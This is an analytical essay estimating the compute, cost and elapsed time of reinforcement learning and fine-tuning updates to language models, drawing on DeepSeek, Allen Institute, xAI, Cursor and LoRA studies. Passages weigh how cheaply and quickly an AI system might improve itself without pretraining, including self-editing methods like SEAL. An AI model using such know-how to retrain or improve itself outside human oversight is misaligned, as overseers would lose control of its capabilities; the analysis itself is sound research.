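Erdil's early estimate is too high because it is based on too many tokens. It allows 6 × 10²³ FLOP for 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 FLOP per active weight per token, which is close to the 10 used here. But 2 trillion tokens spread over R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would be 376,000 tokens each, almost six times the highest limit DeepSeek allowed. Erdil was estimating R1, not R1-Zero, but the figure is still too high because R1's own training took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

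Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the 2,664,000 used to pretrain V3. Its share of FLOP was about a sixth as large because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour. Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, assuming answers of 10,000 tokens, it averaged about 5.4 × 10¹³, roughly 5% of its peak.

R1-Zero's RL share in GPU-hours was six times its share in FLOP, or ten times if the answers averaged 6,000 tokens. In the worked example with a 40-billion-weight model, the GPU-hour share was less than twice the FLOP share. Generation is the most likely cause of R1-Zero's larger gap. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time on 512 chips, or 16 per chip. Piché and colleagues' chip could efficiently handle about 128 at a time, though with a much smaller model. DeepSeek's system also moved models out of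 the chips' memory after each phase and loaded others.

This gap affects compute estimates based on chip time. Epoch AI converted Llama-Nemotron Ultra's 140,000 GPU-hours into FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak, but noted that the rate might be different for reinforcement learning. If the chips ran at 5%, as R1-Zero's seem to have done, the total would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used to pretrain the original Llama model.

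R1's training compute also depends on whether the total includes R1-Zero. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write several thousand examples of reasoning, had people and another model rewrite them to be more readable, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the results. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on 800,000 further examples, and ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so one pass over them would take about 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of pretraining. A developer who already had R1-Zero could have trained R1 with 1.5% of V3's pretraining GPU-hours, but DeepSeek had to train both models.

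The reinforcement learning was cheap for what it achieved. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also did well in programming competitions and on graduate-level science questions. This refutes reading (a), that any change to a model's weights takes months. It is weaker evidence against reading (b), which concerns large gains in general ability, because R1-Zero remained limited at writing and open-ended questions and sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 to fix these problems. Training both models took 278 hours in total, or under twelve days, not counting the preparation of examples.

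### Share of the calendar

R1-Zero's training took 198 hours, about 15% of the 54 days that V3's pretraining took. The RL share is 3.8% in GPU-hours and 0.6% in FLOP. The elapsed-time ratio is the highest because DeepSeek used only 512 chips for RL, a quarter as many as for pretraining.

The Allen Institute's model shows the same pattern. Pretraining, including the stages for specialised text and long documents, took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs. After releasing a first version, the institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extension used 11% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but took 45% as many days. If other developers also use small clusters for reinforcement learning, its low share of FLOP or GPU-hours is a poor guide to how long an update takes.

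The institute may have needed its other chips for something else. But more chips would probably not have shortened either developer's run proportionally, because each round of reinforcement learning has to wait for the longest answers. DeepSeek reduced the number of waits by splitting each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 updates, so R1-Zero's 10,400 updates needed only 650 rounds of generation. Each round, including its updates, took about 18 minutes on average. At 50 tokens a second, an answer at the lower of the two length limits would take 11 minutes to write. If DeepSeek had generated new answers for every update and waited that long each time, the run would have taken at least 79 days, longer than V3's pretraining. After the first update in each round, the other 15 learned from slightly outdated answers, but this seems to have done little harm.

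Evon v3.3 had by far the shortest run. Its released version had only 40 steps of reinforcement learning, which took 763 GPU-hours, or about three hours if Gnani used the same 256 chips as in earlier stages. The model's accuracy on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51% to 86%. But Raj and colleagues found that most of the gain came from how the model formatted its answers. The test checks for the final answer in a marked box, and before reinforcement learning the model often left the box out. Changing only how often it used the box reproduced 94% of the gain.

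The same run also did some damage. On one set of questions in Indian languages, the share that the model answered in English rose from 9% to 92%, because the scoring did not reward answering in the language of the question. A few hours of training can greatly improve or worsen a model's behaviour, and a large rise in a test score does not always mean a similar gain in ability.

### Costs outside the count

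Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time because they considered a single dollar figure unrepresentative, and their account includes details that such figures usually leave out. They fine-tuned the model in four parallel runs with different learning rates. Each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,000 GPU-hours, and the four together took 37,000. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. A set of trials of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, needed only 18 hours but was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days, including at least one lost to crashes.

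Post-training thus took nine days in all, during which the institute had 1,024 chips reserved for the project. This reserved time came to about 221,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what pretraining used and 24 times what one fine-tuning run used. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to run several experiments because the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining. Better theory or automated tuning could presumably save some of this time.

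Pretraining also loses time to crashes and other engineering problems. At its normal speed of 1,960 tokens a second per chip, the Allen Institute's model would have needed about 780,000 GPU-hours for the first 5.5 trillion tokens, but these problems raised the total to about 977,000, a quarter more. DeepSeek's figure of 2,664,000 GPU-hours for V3 is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, so the company may have calculated it from a steady rate instead of adding up all the time its chips were in use. If so, R1-Zero's true share could be somewhat lower than 3.8%.

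Experiments before the main run can use more computing time than the run itself. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with 30 billion weights, and its count for R1 excludes those trials. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales, and their largest single run took 100,000 of those hours. Because this was a research project, the share spent on experiments is probably higher than it would be for a developer with a settled method. Gnani's figures exclude tests, failed runs and unreleased versions of the model. In one of the excluded tests, the company trained on 120 billion tokens to choose a mixture of languages. At the speed of the main run, this would have taken about 3,100 GPU-hours, four times as many as the released model's reinforcement learning took.

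The shares for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are low for a different reason. Microsoft had already fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and NVIDIA had used reasoning written by R1. Both models could therefore imitate skills that another company had paid to develop by reinforcement learning. Microsoft's own reinforcement learning run had only 90 steps, each with 8 attempts at 64 problems. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 460 million tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a figure it read off a chart. These low shares are good evidence that a developer can copy an ability cheaply, but they are a poor guide to the cost of producing a new one.

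Many developers also start from a base model that someone else has trained. Gnani continued the pretraining of an NVIDIA model on 1.27 trillion tokens, so the 35,000 GPU-hours in the table exclude NVIDIA's own pretraining. If NVIDIA had trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as were used for V3, this would have taken about 385,000 GPU-hours at Gnani's speed, and Gnani's reinforcement learning would be about 0.2% of that figure.

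A developer who wants to improve an existing model has already paid for the base model and waited for it, so its training can usually be left out when assessing the premise that training takes months. Trials and failed runs should be counted because they delay the improved model. At the Allen Institute, they were part of the nine days between the end of pretraining and the first finished model.

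## How much computing closed developers put into reinforcement learning

Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mostly given relative figures when disclosing their training compute, for example that one model's reinforcement learning (RL) used ten times as much compute as the last one's. They usually leave out the starting amount and often the unit, so outside analysts have had to guess the absolute amount. There is good evidence that RL compute grew very quickly from late 2024, but much weaker evidence about how large a share of training compute it has become.

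### Statements from four companies

OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first widely known reasoning model, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In the livestream announcing its successor, o3, OpenAI showed a chart of both models' scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3, which came out four months after o1, used ten times as much compute. The presenters did not explain which compute the chart counted.

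Epoch AI concludes that the chart's compute figures almost certainly cover reinforcement learning alone. The chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the figures included all training, OpenAI would have had to test versions whose pretraining had hardly begun. Epoch AI assumes, in a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, that GPT-4o, the presumed base model, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A ten-thousandth of that is roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was very poor at competition mathematics.

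The argument is convincing, but it establishes only a ratio. For the absolute amount, Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models, so reinforcement learning could have added either a little or a lot to the total.

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Amodei knew Anthropic's costs but presumably had to guess at its competitors', and Epoch AI is unsure whether he had particular models in mind. His range fits DeepSeek's records, which show that training R1-Zero and R1 and making their training examples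 cost about $294,000 in total, at $2 per GPU-hour.

Epoch AI converts "hundreds of millions" of dollars into more than 10²⁶ FLOP, using the price of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. That estimate is probably too high for reinforcement learning, which performs fewer operations per GPU-hour than pretraining. At R1-Zero's efficiency, $200 million would buy about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Six months after Amodei's essay, xAI claimed in *Grok 4* (2025), its announcement of a new model, that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. The run used over ten times as much compute as any before it. xAI also reported that better infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it had expanded its checkable training problems from mainly mathematics and programming to many more fields.

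The announcement charts accuracy during training against compute, with and without tools, on a set of expert-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The chart is evidence that more compute raised the score, but it does not show how compute was divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Press reports of the launch give three versions of the tenfold claim. According to the news site The Information, xAI said that Grok 4's reinforcement learning took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's. R&D World reports that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, claimed a tenfold increase in training as a whole, while his co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more reinforcement learning than any rival model. Ba is unlikely to have known this, because rivals don't publish their figures. Musk's version is also hard to reconcile with the announcement. If reinforcement learning matched pretraining, it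 would only double the total, so a tenfold rise would also require about five times as much pretraining as for Grok 3.

xAI could have meant either FLOP or GPU-hours by "pretraining scale". If it meant equal GPU-hours, RL used fewer FLOP than pretraining, about 57% as many at the efficiencies assumed in the worked example with 40 billion weights, or about 17% as many at R1-Zero's efficiencies.

The most explicit claim that later training has overtaken pretraining comes from Cursor, a much smaller company that makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it, starting from base models that others have pretrained. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, which came out a few months earlier and had the same base. It also reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 took more compute than the base model's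 pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning for Composer 1 took at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

Cursor gave no figures or unit, and it would not name the base model when it launched Composer 1, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much compute "more than pretraining" was. If the base model was small, it could be far less than a leading developer uses. The proportion was higher still for the later Composer 2.5. Cursor states that 85% of that model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on an open base model. If the other 15% was the base model's pretraining, Cursor's part was almost six times as large, although "additional training" probably includes some continued pretraining.

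### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon have to slow. That compute had grown tenfold in about four months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by ten adds only 9% to a run's total if it starts at 1% of the run, but makes the total more than five times as large if it starts at half.

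The date at which the two meet depends on three quantities. If *F* is the total compute of the largest runs, *R* is the compute for reinforcement learning in the leading reasoning models, and *m* is the number of months that *R* takes to grow tenfold, then:

years until they meet = log₁₀(*F*/*R*) / (12/*m* − log₁₀ 4)

Epoch AI put the frontier of total compute above 10²⁶ FLOP and thought that reinforcement learning compute might be near the early estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would reach the frontier after 11 months, in about April 2026. If it grew tenfold every three or five months, it would take 8 or 15 months. Epoch AI likewise concluded that reinforcement learning might reach the frontier within a year.

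However, the early estimate for R1 was too high. Judging by DeepSeek's records, R1-Zero took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth as much. If the projection starts from that lower figure, the two meet in about November 2026, seven months later than with the early estimate. Growth is so fast that even a large error in the starting amount makes little difference to the date.

From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as compute for training runs as a whole, by a factor of about 4 a year instead of 1,000. Epoch AI observed that the curves published by OpenAI and DeepSeek were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points to a score. If that pattern held, a developer's scores would rise about a fifth as fast as before, because its compute would grow by 0.6 of a tenfold increase a year instead of three. The philosopher Toby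 Ord has questioned how much each tenfold increase helps.

Epoch AI also said growth might stop sooner if developers run out of suitable problems or find that reinforcement learning does little for skills outside mathematics and programming. But much of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case the models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

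### Evidence since the forecast

OpenAI departed from the forecast with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most language models had needed 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

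Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The cost of the final run falls from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training rises from 1% of pretraining to 10%, although the developer spends no more on it. A rising RL share can therefore come partly from cheaper pretraining. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

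OpenAI could in principle have produced an even better model by applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training methods need a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and collecting good training problems also takes time. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

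This complicates the forecast, which assumed that the largest runs would keep growing while reinforcement learning caught up with them. A developer that pretrains a smaller model can reach parity between the two stages sooner, and still have plenty of room to increase both. The available evidence on the ratio is as follows:

| Model | Date | Later training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
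| OpenAI's o-series | 2024–25 | 1% to 30% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "pretraining scale" (RL) | company statement, unit not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure, but probably well above 1% | Epoch AI's inference |
| Composer 1 | late 2025 | at least 5% (RL) | calculated from Composer 1.5 |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% (all post-training) | company statement, unit not given |
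| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% (including any further pretraining) | company statement, unit not given |

The ratios mostly rise, as the forecast implies, but the high figures for 2026 all come from one company that didn't pay for its base models' pretraining. Among open models, DeepSeek-V3.2's ratio was only somewhere above 10% in December 2025. There seems to be no outside estimate of the RL share for any 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public figure for its compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

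Financial records are a better test of whether tenfold growth every four months could have continued. Starting from Amodei's $1 million in January 2025, spending on one model's reinforcement learning would have reached $1 billion in January 2026 and $10 billion in May. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, including the cost of serving customers. Growth at that rate must therefore have ended by about the spring of 2026, at least for Anthropic. Cheaper or more efficient training could have extended it only briefly. A sixfold gain in efficiency, like the one xAI reported, would have added about three months.

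Later growth will probably also be close to the rate Epoch AI forecast. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in that half-year, about five times as much as a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a dollar also buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, their computing grows about 4 to 5.4 times a year. Computing for reinforcement learning cannot grow faster than that for long without taking chips away from other uses.

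The slowdown is therefore close to certain, but the RL share at which it happened is unknown. Anthropic's filing does not separate training from research, or one training stage from another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. However, a company-wide allocation would not show the RL share of one model, because it also covers experiments and several models at once.

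OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published curves of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. If reinforcement learning contributes a growing share of a model's ability, a limit on loss alone would miss more and more of the progress.

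### The price of a frontier update

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million to train, but warns that the estimate relies on often vague statements by xAI. If half of the GPU-hours went to reinforcement learning, that stage cost about $245 million, or about 800 times what DeepSeek had spent on R1-Zero and R1 together.

Such an update is no longer cheap, but it can still be fairly quick. If xAI could use all 200,000 of its chips and keep them busy, 123 million GPU-hours would take 26 days, compared with under twelve days of training for DeepSeek's two models. The update would cost about 800 times as much but take only about twice as long, because xAI had nearly 400 times as many chips.

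Small updates are as cheap as before. A developer can still do a training run the size of R1-Zero's for about $200,000, and Cursor updates a deployed model about every five hours. Improving the best existing model is more expensive, because developers have already made the gains that cost $1 million. If gains are log-linear, the next gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last.

This weakens one reply to the premise that training takes months, which is that an AI system might skip pretraining and improve itself through reinforcement learning at negligible cost. That was a reasonable argument in January 2025. At the scale xAI claims, another large gain by the same method would require chip time worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the system would compete for it with the next pretraining run. The training could still finish in weeks, so the higher cost does not establish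 reading (b), that large general gains take months. But few organisations could afford the attempt, and even the largest could make only a few at a time.

### The cost of finding a good update

These prices cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, for generating training data, and for models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with this other spending at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the research and development (R&D) spending that the companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

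| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' own accounts, but the cost of final runs is an estimate in all three cases. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is a lower limit, because Denain and Wu removed the video models' training from the cost of final runs but could not remove video research from the total.

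OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It also assumed that the largest final run, GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

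The comparison is in dollars, and final training's shares would probably be higher in FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs or after a failure, so a dollar spent on research buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. The estimates for reinforcement learning also depend on chip efficiency. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips reach 5% to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, but in their appendix they assume 1% to 10%. R1-Zero's 5% falls within both ranges. The difference between the ranges should have little effect on the overall result unless reinforcement learning was a large part of the final runs.

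At these ratios, a developer spends between $4 and $10 on R&D compute for every dollar of final training. The ratio for reinforcement learning alone could be quite different, because the figures also include research on pretraining, video and the company's other projects. It may be higher, judging by GPT-5. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

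A company that follows others can avoid some of this cost by reading their publications, training on text their models generate, or concentrating on methods it knows have worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. An AI system trying to surpass the best existing model would have no leader to copy, so OpenAI's ratio is probably the better guide to what its search would cost.

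## Experiments with small training budgets

Research groups and small companies have measured how much a model improves from updates that cost a few hundred dollars or less. Most used LoRA, which needs far fewer chips than training every weight. In some experiments, a model or an AI agent also did part of the work people usually do, such as choosing the training data.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

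In September 2025, Thinking Machines published a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The company tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tested each condition at a range of learning rates. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so testing both at a single rate would have put at least one method at a disadvantage.

For supervised fine-tuning, the company used two public datasets, one of instructions with answers and one of worked reasoning, and measured how well each model predicted the text. High-rank LoRA learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then slowed, probably because its small matrices ran out of capacity. The model still improved after that point, but it learned less from each example. LoRA can make post-training cheaper because typical post-training datasets fit within its capacity,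 but it can't replace pretraining, which uses datasets too large for it.

LoRA also fell behind full fine-tuning when each update used a large batch of examples. In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with the batch size, and raising LoRA's rank did not close it. Both methods learned best from small batches, so the gap may not matter much for the final result. It could still matter for speed, because large batches let a developer spread each update over more chips and finish sooner.

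LoRA's inventors recommended adding it only to the attention layers. When Thinking Machines did this, the model learned less than it did with LoRA on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, even though both versions had about 250 million trainable weights.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems. The company avoided Qwen models for this test because their pretraining had included data that improves mathematical performance, which would have made the effect of reinforcement learning harder to isolate. On the MATH dataset, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which provided far fewer bits of information than the rank-1 matrices could store.

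Thinking Machines got similar results when it trained Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems. The learning curve at every LoRA rank was almost the same as with full fine-tuning, and the models did about equally well on AIME problems outside the training set. The company capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so it is less clear whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning on much longer reasoning. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that trains models with LoRA, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

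### Replications and contrary results

An earlier Google paper, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), reports a similar result for an older kind of reinforcement learning that relies on human ratings. LoRA performed about as well as full training on six datasets, while making reinforcement learning up to 30% faster and using up to 27% less memory.

Hugging Face, which maintains a library for post-training, later reproduced Thinking Machines' rank-1 result on a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored very similarly on the training problems, and LoRA used much less memory. This was a weaker test because Hugging Face compared only training scores and used a single learning rate for each method.

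LoRA saves a smaller share of the compute in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because it doesn't reduce the compute needed for generation. In the worked example with 40 billion weights, generation took 57% of the GPU-hours, so cutting the training arithmetic by a third would reduce the total by only about 14%. LoRA's main advantage in reinforcement learning is probably that it needs less memory, and so fewer chips.

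*RL Learning with LoRA*, by an engineer who writes as kalomaze, reports more mixed results. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights, LoRA with rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning at sorting names alphabetically over several turns. On a harder task, putting shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were well behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. The gaps between ranks were even wider in mathematics.

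The low ranks were still improving when the runs ended, so they might have caught up eventually. But if they need many more steps, training takes longer, which is a disadvantage even if the final score is the same. Part of the difference from Thinking Machines' results could be because kalomaze did not search for the best learning rate at each rank.

The clearest disagreement is with Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, who compared full training with about a dozen cheaper methods. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics for 1,024 steps and report these averages over six tests:

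| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| Full training | 44.9% |
| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 46.6% |

By these figures, training at rank 1 produced no measurable improvement. But Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA, they tried only lower ones. LoRA also did better at rank 16 than at rank 32, which suggests that a difference of a point or two may be noise.

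The averages are also hard to reconcile with the individual test scores. The plain mean of the six scores is 36.6% for the untrained model, 36.6% for LoRA at rank 32 and 38.8% for full training. If the plain mean is the better guide, LoRA gained nothing even at rank 32. That would be surprising, because other researchers have used LoRA successfully on the same base model. The settings may be the cause. With a larger model of 7 billion weights, LoRA scored 54.8% and the best variant 55.5%, but the comparison at that size did not include full training.

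Evidence of the capacity limit in supervised fine-tuning is more consistent. Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, fine-tuned models to write clinical notes. By 30,000 examples, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, for a total of 30 million tokens, or roughly 30 million bits. If networks store 2 bits per weight and Baseten's model was about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-4 adapter could hold 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter 48 million. The estimated limit therefore falls between ranks 4 and 8, as it did in Baseten's results, although the model's size is a guess.

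LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). Models that score equally well on the task they were trained for might therefore behave differently on other tasks.

LoRA at a rank of 16 or more seems close to full fine-tuning for most post-training. Rank 1 is enough for some tasks but too slow for others. None of these comparisons used a model as large as the leading ones, so the results may differ for those.

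### Tina's nine-dollar update

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train small reasoning models from a base model with 1.5 billion weights. They used two NVIDIA L40S chips, which rented for about $1 an hour each. Their best model cost $9, of which $8 paid for about eight GPU-hours of training and $1 for evaluation. It scored 43.33% on the 2024 AIME and averaged 50.6% over six tests of mathematics and science. Four of the five main Tina models beat models that other groups had made from the same base by training all of its weights.

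The $9 covers only the best checkpoint. Training and evaluating all the checkpoints in that run cost $31, and all the experiments together cost $798. Wang and colleagues also estimate that Tina was 260 times cheaper than earlier work, but they seem to be comparing it with the most expensive of the five other models, which cost $3,629. Three of the others cost $42 each.

The AIME score is also imprecise, because the test has only 30 questions and the main results count one attempt at each. A score of 43.33% means 13 correct answers. The researchers reported the best of several checkpoints, apparently chosen using the same tests, which probably raised the scores a little.

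Most of Tina's ability came from its base model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on reasoning generated by R1. Yin and colleagues, who started from the same base, measured its score on the 2024 AIME at 32.4% before further training. Tina's gain was therefore about 11 percentage points, or three questions, although the two groups evaluated the models slightly differently. DeepSeek had spent about $294,000 training R1-Zero and R1, more than 30,000 times the cost of Tina's $9 update, and millions more pretraining V3.

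Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA mainly taught the model a format for its reasoning and left its knowledge largely unchanged. This is plausible, because training on 93,700 problems instead of 1,390 raised the average score only from 48.5% to 49.3%. Raj and colleagues likewise found that most of Evon v3.3's gain in mathematics came from how the model presented its answers.

Tina is good evidence that a developer who already has a capable model can make a useful update in hours, at almost no further cost. It is weak evidence against reading (b), that any large gain in general ability takes months, because the update mostly brought out abilities that the base model had already learned from a much stronger model.

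### A model that writes its own training data

People chose the training data and settings in all the experiments above. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model do part of this work. Their method, SEAL, trains a model to write "self-edits", which are training examples or settings for its own next update.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to learn facts from short passages. The model read a passage and listed statements that followed from it. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on those statements with LoRA, then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

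The researchers used an outer loop of reinforcement learning to train the model to write better statements. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five different lists, and the researchers trained three copies of the model on each list and tested them. They kept the highest-scoring list for each passage and fine-tuned the original model on those 50 lists. Each round needed 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 small updates, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. Two rounds used about 24 GPU-hours, or roughly $50 at $2 per GPU-hour.

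| Training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after two rounds | 47.0% |

After twelve hours of training, the small model could write study material for itself that was about as useful as GPT-4.1's. When the update covered 200 passages at once, the small model did better, scoring 43.8% compared with 39.4% for GPT-4.1.

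However, a better prompt helped even more than reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing what followed from it, the score rose from 39.7% to 49.4%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.6%, the best result.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B tried to solve visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, after fine-tuning on a few examples of each puzzle. The model chose from a list of ways to create extra examples, such as rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Reinforcement learning, which took two or three hours on one chip, raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%.

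The human-made setup succeeded every time, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that were solvable with good settings. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The model learned to choose among the available settings but did not find a better setup than the human-made one.

SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds to train and test each candidate update, but when the researchers applied several updates in a row, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Qwen2.5 could already understand the passages when they were in its prompt, so for a handful of documents it would be simpler to include the text there.

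SEAL is somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than ordinary fine-tuning is, because the model helps shape its own update. But people still write the training program and decide what counts as an improvement. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with Qwen3 8B, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model, but in both studies the model can supply only data and settings to a fixed procedure.

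### Training on a single problem

A model can also update its weights while it works on one hard problem. *LADDER* (2025) describes an early version of this for mathematical integration. The model generates easier variants of a question, practises on them with reinforcement learning, answers the question, and returns to its original weights before the next question.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to open research problems and programming contests. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with LoRA at rank 32. Each run has 50 steps. At each step, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, a program scores them, and the training program updates the weights. A run costs about $500 on Tinker, or about two cents per candidate solution.

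Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a researcher looking for a discovery needs only one excellent solution. The method therefore maximises a quantity that gives far more weight to the best attempts:

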